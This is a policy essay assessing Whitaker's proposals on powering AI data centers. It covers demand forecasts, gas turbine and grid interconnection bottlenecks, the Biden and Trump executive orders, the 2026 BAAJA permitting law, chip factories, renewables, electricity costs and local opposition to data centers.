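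Amory Lovins, a physicist and co-founder of the energy research group RMI, argues that forecasts of AI's electricity demand are too high. In 1976 he correctly predicted that American energy use would grow far more slowly than officials expected.

Forecasters have overestimated computers' electricity use before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that half of the American grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. But American electricity use stayed almost flat from 2005 to 2023. Mills, whom Whitaker cites on energy, now runs the National Center for Energy Analytics, whose report *The Rise of AI* projects that AI will require 75 to 100 GW of new generating capacity.

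Developers' requests for grid power are a poor guide to what they will build. They often file requests before they have customers, or file for the same project in several places. In October 2025, data centers were seeking 143.5 GW from ERCOT, the main Texas grid, where total demand had never exceeded 85.9 GW, according to *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an essay in Whitaker's own magazine, Works in Progress.

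Better efficiency has not reduced AI's total power use, because labs used the gains to train larger models and serve more users. It does help explain why training runs have used less power than Whitaker projected. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it came close to the best American models with a fraction of the compute. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* describes how this led some people to conclude that AI might not need giant data centers.

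Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the energy use of data centers for decades, said in The Atlantic's *The False AI Energy Crisis* that "there is no explosive electricity demand at the national level." That is still true. Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026) reports that American generation rose 2.8% that year. Renewables Now reported that the Energy Information Administration expected growth of only 1.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027. The sceptics have been less accurate about AI itself, since its data centers have kept growing about as fast as the trend implied. Even a modest national increase can be very hard to supply when one site in Indiana needs a gigawatt of it.

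### Whitaker's answer on supply

Whitaker expects shale to meet much of the new demand. He notes that American petroleum production grew by 7.9% a year between 2009 and 2019. He argues that if the government lets production continue, along with the growth of wind and solar, "it will be able to meet electricity demands."

At 7.9% a year, the pace of the shale boom, output grows about 2.1-fold in a decade, while Whitaker's demand series grows 100,000-fold. A small load can still grow much faster than a huge supply for some time without causing trouble. If all American electricity generation grew by 7.9% a year from 2024, it would add about 2,500 TWh by 2030, almost three times what a 100 GW run would use. But by 2032 the series would reach 1,000 GW, or 8,760 TWh a year, more than the roughly 7,900 TWh the entire country would be generating. Growth at the shale boom's pace would therefore be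 enough for a few years and then fall far short. It would also be extraordinary for electricity, whose use last grew by even 5% a year between the 1950s and the 1970s.

Growth in oil production is also a poor measure of how quickly Pennsylvania could produce electricity. Whitaker's source for the growth rate is a Reuters article about shale oil, which came largely from Texas and North Dakota, but the Marcellus is a gas field. Petroleum generated less than 1% of American electricity in 2025, while gas generated 41%.

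Whitaker cites a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that makes a better argument. Aschenbrenner writes that American gas production more than doubled in a decade. The Marcellus and the neighboring Utica Shale yield about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to generate extra electricity. He estimates that about 1,200 new wells could supply a 100 GW cluster. By his own figures, it would take closer to 1,450, but 40 rigs could still drill that many in a year, so there is probably enough gas. Whitaker leaves out Aschenbrenner's next point, that "the harder part" would be building enough turbines.

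Solar power in Texas would also have been a better example than oil. ERCOT's maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, growth of about 53% a year. But AI training needs steady power, and today's batteries run down after a few hours.

### What holds supply back

Deregulation can do very little to relieve the shortage of gas turbines. The largest manufacturers have sold most of their production for years ahead. They expect to sell about $100 billion worth over five years, or roughly 100 GW, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Those turbines have to serve every customer, and American AI data centers alone may need that much capacity by 2030. If the government approved gas plants faster, more developers would be waiting for the same turbines.

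Money could help more. Power generation makes up about 7% of the cost of a data center, so AI companies could pay double for it and raise the total by only 7%. For 100 GW, that would mean an extra $100 billion, or about 20 years of the manufacturers' current capital spending. But new factories take time, and manufacturers will hesitate to build them if they believe Lovins.

Permits matter less for gas turbines at a data center than Whitaker suggests. In Abilene, the permit took two weeks, so an exemption would have saved hardly any time. In Memphis, xAI could at first draw only 8 MW from the grid and installed 422 MW of turbines on site. Officials review such projects because they can pollute the air. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in neighborhoods near the Memphis site, and the turbines reportedly had no pollution controls.

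Connecting to the grid is a bigger obstacle. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to them. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median at 60 months in 2025.

The process is slow partly because each project affects the ones behind it. The grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand, works out which upgrades the new plant would require, and tells the developer the cost. If the developer drops out, the operator may have to repeat its studies for other projects that relied on those upgrades. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. One wind farm was already running when a new study raised its bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million.

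Regulators are partly responsible for the queue, since they require operators to take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in it. Abolishing these rules would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to check that a new plant won't overload the lines. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue and letting plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when the grid is under strain. ERCOT already allows this kind of early connection by default, and it connects projects faster than any other American grid. According to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*, a Berkeley Lab study partly attributes this speed to ERCOT's freedom from federal interconnection procedures. That finding is some of the best evidence for Whitaker's general view of regulation, though ERCOT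 forecasts that it will be short of power in the summer of 2028.

Recent experience suggests that such reforms take about three years to make a visible difference. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission changed the interconnection rules in 2023, and most regions applied them the next year, according to the American Public Power Association. Developers withdrew a record 733 GW of proposed plants in 2025, and waiting times began to improve in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Market conditions may also have contributed to these changes. The queue still held 1,919 GW in June 2026, about one and a half times the combined capacity of the country's large power plants.

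New power lines take even longer. Power developers in one survey named transmission construction as the main cause of delay. Aschenbrenner says permitting, utility regulation and NEPA stretch projects from a few years to a decade, and Whitaker's remedy fits that problem well. But crews still have to build a line after officials approve it, so reforms made in 2026 would bring most of their benefit after 2030. The same is true of nuclear power, since a large new reactor takes about a decade. Amazon's "nuclear-powered data center", which Whitaker cites as evidence that companies are preparing for the demand, draws on an existing plant and added no generating capacity.

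The grid could also supply more power from its existing plants. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year. A Council on Foreign Relations article citing Duke University research puts the figure at roughly 100 GW without new plants or lines. Existing plants would burn more fuel, and AI companies would have to let expensive chips sit idle during heat waves. Ostrovsky points out that the companies would already be doing this if it were easy. But this approach needs no new turbines or transmission lines, so regulators could probably get results sooner by offering faster connections to flexible data centers than by approving more gas plants.

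## What governments did, and who should decide and pay

Since July 2024, federal policy has moved much closer to what Whitaker wanted. This doesn't show that he influenced it, because technology companies, energy firms and other think tanks were asking for many of the same things.

### Federal land without the bargain

The closest match to Whitaker's energy compromise came from Joe Biden, a Democrat. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He told the Defense and Energy Departments to find, if possible, at least three sites each where companies could lease federal land for data centers able to train leading models. Tenants were to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. In return for the leases, they would have to meet federal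 security standards.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump revoked that order and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14318. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land but on very different terms:

| | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Tenants must protect model weights to federal standards | No rule on model weights; leases on military bases depend on the bases' own security needs |
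| Testing | Tenants must agree to work with the government on evaluating their models | No requirement |
| Power | Tenants must buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour | No clean-power rule; the order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Cost | Tenants pay for land, environmental reviews and grid work | The Commerce Department must set up financial support, such as loans, grants or tax incentives |

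The administration objected to the climate and diversity requirements in Biden's order, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Some of Biden's conditions were hard to meet, because few clean sources can match a data center's demand at every hour, and almost none of those could have been built by 2027. But the administration revoked the whole order, including its security rules, which had nothing to do with climate or diversity. In the AI Action Plan, published the same day, the administration proposed to work with developers on security and to build high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. The point of Whitaker's compromise was to make help with energy or land conditional on a lab's security, but the plan did not do this.

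Federal land has mattered less than Whitaker and Anthropic hoped. The Energy Department named 16 candidate sites in April 2025 and chose four of them that July, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. But developers put the vast majority of data centers on private land (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*). The government would therefore have little to offer most of the industry if it wanted to exchange land for security measures.

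### The permitting law

Whitaker wanted government to exempt energy projects from environmental review where possible. NEPA already allows this for some actions. An agency normally writes a long environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects, or a shorter environmental assessment if it expects none or isn't sure. It can skip both if the action falls under a *categorical exclusion*, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action, such as routine maintenance, that an agency has found does not normally have significant effects.

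In his July order, Trump told agencies to list existing exclusions that could help data centers and to create new ones. The usual test still applies, so an agency could exclude a short connecting line more easily than a huge campus with its own gas plant.

Going further required Congress to act. On December 18, 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. The bill would have narrowed the range of effects that agencies must study under NEPA and given opponents 150 days to sue, instead of up to six years. Eleven Democrats supported it, but the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, in its summary *Still Missing Pieces* (2025), warned of stiff opposition from three Democratic senators, including Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich.

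The SPEED Act did not become law on its own. Whitehouse and Heinrich instead wrote a broader bill with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. Democrats were angry that the administration had blocked wind and solar projects, and wanted to stop officials from revoking permits for political reasons. By June 2026 this protection seemed "increasingly central to reaching a deal", according to the Tiber Creek Group's *Energy Spotlight Permitting Certainty* (2026).

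The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) by 62 to 33, and the House passed it by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Trump signed it on December 3, 2026.

The act gives agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. After an impact statement, they have 90 or 120 days to decide on the remaining approvals. The act also limits lawsuits and makes issued permits harder to revoke. Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that it gives the federal government more authority over where some interstate power lines go. That should help speed up the construction of transmission lines, where Whitaker's diagnosis was strongest.

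The White House Council of Economic Advisers found that recent impact statements took an average of 4.2 years. It estimates that finishing them in two years would eventually raise national output by 0.28% to 0.56% and save the average household $178 to $251 a year on electricity. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports these figures. These gains depend on agencies meeting the deadlines, which is far from certain, because Congress set the same one-year and two-year limits in 2023 but let agencies extend them.

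Two days after its signing, BAAJA had produced no measurable results. Agencies have until about June 2027 to change their rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, has until about June 2028 to write a new rule on planning power plants and transmission lines together.

The law will also do less for data centers themselves than its critics and admirers suggest. It should speed up the power lines and pipelines that serve them, but most data centers need few federal approvals. Some now need even fewer, because a court ruled that the Clean Water Act protects fewer waters. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports that the ruling has let new data centers move through federal permitting much faster.

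### Chips

Whitaker came closest to getting what he wanted on chip factories. The Building Chips in America Act of October 2024 exempts a CHIPS Act project from NEPA review if construction began by the end of that year, if the federal money is a loan, or if grants cover no more than 10% of the cost. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger NEPA, including for semiconductor plants. Since most CHIPS Act grants are far below half, this removes most of the problem Whitaker described, unless a court rejects the presumption.

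It is hard to say how much time the exemption saved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021, before the CHIPS Act, and began mass production there in late 2024. Micron's planned memory-chip factory near Syracuse, New York, better supports Whitaker's case. Micron announced it in October 2022 and broke ground only in January 2026, after a long environmental review. But a federal exemption would not have removed the review required by New York's own law.

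The United States can now make some of the most advanced AI chips. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. That same month, the packaging company Amkor began building a plant in Arizona, where it expected to start production in early 2028. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico, using its own methods. Whitaker was right to list packaging alongside manufacturing, because packaging has been slower to arrive.

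The administration also moved toward his other two chip proposals, though not exactly as he suggested. It promised in the AI Action Plan to remove "extraneous policy requirements" from CHIPS Act projects, which would cover the diversity provisions he disliked. It also converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10% in the company, whereas he had wanted grants reserved for makers of state-of-the-art AI chips.

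### Wind and solar

Whitaker wanted every source of energy, especially those that companies can deploy quickly. Federal policy since 2025 has favored some sources and obstructed others.

The federal government has helped gas, coal and nuclear power. Trump ordered faster licensing of reactors, and from May 2025 the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. On December 2, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that sharply limits states' power to hold up pipelines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act.

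Wind and solar have fared much worse. On his first day in office, Trump stopped new offshore wind leasing and paused federal approvals for wind farms. In July 2025 he signed a tax law that ends credits for most wind and solar projects that start construction after July 4, 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026 that the administration was paying $765 million to end offshore wind projects, including some in California.

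This is a serious departure from the Playbook. Solar panels and batteries made up about four-fifths of the generating capacity that developers planned to add in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration. They also don't need gas turbines, which are in short supply. An administration that shared Whitaker's urgency had good reason not to interfere with solar and batteries, even if it preferred gas.

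BAAJA corrects only part of this. A wind farm with a final permit is now safer, but officials who dislike wind can still delay the permit. House Democratic leaders opposed the bill partly because they saw no guarantee that the administration would let low-carbon projects go ahead. Whitehouse has said he wrote the bill to get more renewable energy built, and Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects him and Trump to clash over where the new investment goes.

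### Who pays for the power

Whitaker wrote little about how to share the cost of new power plants and lines. By 2026, that question had become one of the main disputes about data centers.

A household's electricity rate covers generation, long-distance transmission and local distribution, as *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. A new data center can raise or lower that rate. Many of the grid's costs are fixed, so a large customer that uses spare capacity can lower everyone's rate by sharing those costs. If there is no spare capacity, the utility has to build more, and the price of existing power rises in the meantime.

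There is evidence for both effects. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared American states from 2019 to 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. This is only a correlation, and it comes mostly from years when the grid had more spare capacity than it does now.

The evidence from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, suggests that data centers do raise bills. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, at a price set by auction. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year starting in June 2025, bringing the total to $14.7 billion. The added cost is roughly $140 for each of the region's 67 million residents, although businesses pay part of it. The critics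 are therefore right about bills where supply is tight, as it is in PJM, which includes Virginia, the state with the most data centers.

BAAJA requires data centers to pay the transmission costs they cause. Whitehouse called this an end to "data center free-loading" in ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). But a data center that pays these costs can still raise the price of power for its neighbors. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the law would also require developers to supply their own power. If regulators can enforce that, it would solve much of the price problem in PJM.

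They have struggled to do so. In October 2025, Wright asked FERC to take charge of how large users connect to the transmission grid, which states and utilities had mostly decided until then. In June 2026, FERC stopped short of this and told the regional grid operators to fix their own rules (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if they failed.

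The grid operator PJM proposed that in a shortage it would first cut off large users that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and seemed discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM tried again, proposing to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review. Other operators filed plans for flexible data centers and for customers that bring their own power (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). So at the start of December 2026, there was still no uniform federal rule on connecting data centers.

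A separate House bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, leaves states to decide whether to charge large data centers the full cost of new generation and grid upgrades. The version a House committee considered in July 2026 would require state regulators only to consider doing so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. Google and Microsoft support the bill, which suggests that they care more about getting power than about having to pay for it.

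### Local refusal and the moratorium

Whitaker's compromise is a deal between the government and the AI labs. The people who would live next to the data centers, who have since become the industry's most effective opponents, have no part in it, and the Playbook says little about their consent.

In Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. The Pew Research Center found in September 2026 that about three in five would not want one in their community. Liu and colleagues report that voters that November passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 bans. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned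 on pauses or restrictions.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion, that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. That total includes projects delayed by only a few months, so it overstates how much the opposition has stopped. It still suggests that local politics can delay developers longer than the federal reviews Whitaker criticized.

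Residents have good reasons to object besides higher bills. If developers built every gas plant now planned for a data center site, emissions from American power generation would rise by about 10% from their 2025 level, according to BloombergNEF. The EPA has exempted gas plants from some acid rain rules if they serve data centers without connecting to the grid. A group of 185 organizations argued in the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026) that weaker safeguards would increase air pollution and drain local water supplies.

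Many states also give up tax revenue by exempting data centers from sales tax, although a finished data center employs few people for its size. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants states to end these tax breaks. In the Carnegie model, opening a year late costs a data center more than losing typical state incentives, which supports the institute's case. A state that offered quick, predictable decisions could probably keep the tax revenue and still attract developers, at least if neighboring states did not outbid it.

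Residents also object to how companies and officials make these decisions. Developers have often asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents learned of a project only when it was nearly settled. Amazon has stopped using these agreements. BAAJA limits some state powers over water quality and interstate power lines, but leaves zoning and most other permits to states and localities. Mariel Nanasi, who leads a group fighting an Oracle data center in New Mexico, told Bloomberg that "we still have the power to block many destructive projects".

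Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on new data centers until Congress passes stronger safeguards. They share the local concerns about bills and pollution, but Sanders also argues that AI is developing faster than democratic governments can respond, and that a pause would give them time. In making this argument, he accepts Whitaker's premise that progress in AI depends on compute, but treats it as a reason to stop building.

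Supporters of data centers reply that a moratorium would send construction abroad, possibly to the Gulf, and help China catch up. It is also a blunt way to reduce AI risk, because it would stop data centers for ordinary computing and medical research as well as those for training the most advanced models, while labs could keep training on the chips they already have. A limit on the largest training runs would address the danger more directly. But it would not help voters whose electricity bills are rising, and a moratorium would have far less support without them.

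The replies to residents are stronger when they come with an offer. Thierer and Tarnowski of the R Street Institute blame much of the opposition on misinformation, but better information won't persuade someone who objects to the noise or the cost. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to offer more visible benefits, such as roads, schools and better local hospitals. If developers also paid for their own power and accepted limits on pollution, they would answer most practical complaints. Some towns would still refuse, which most of them can do under BAAJA.
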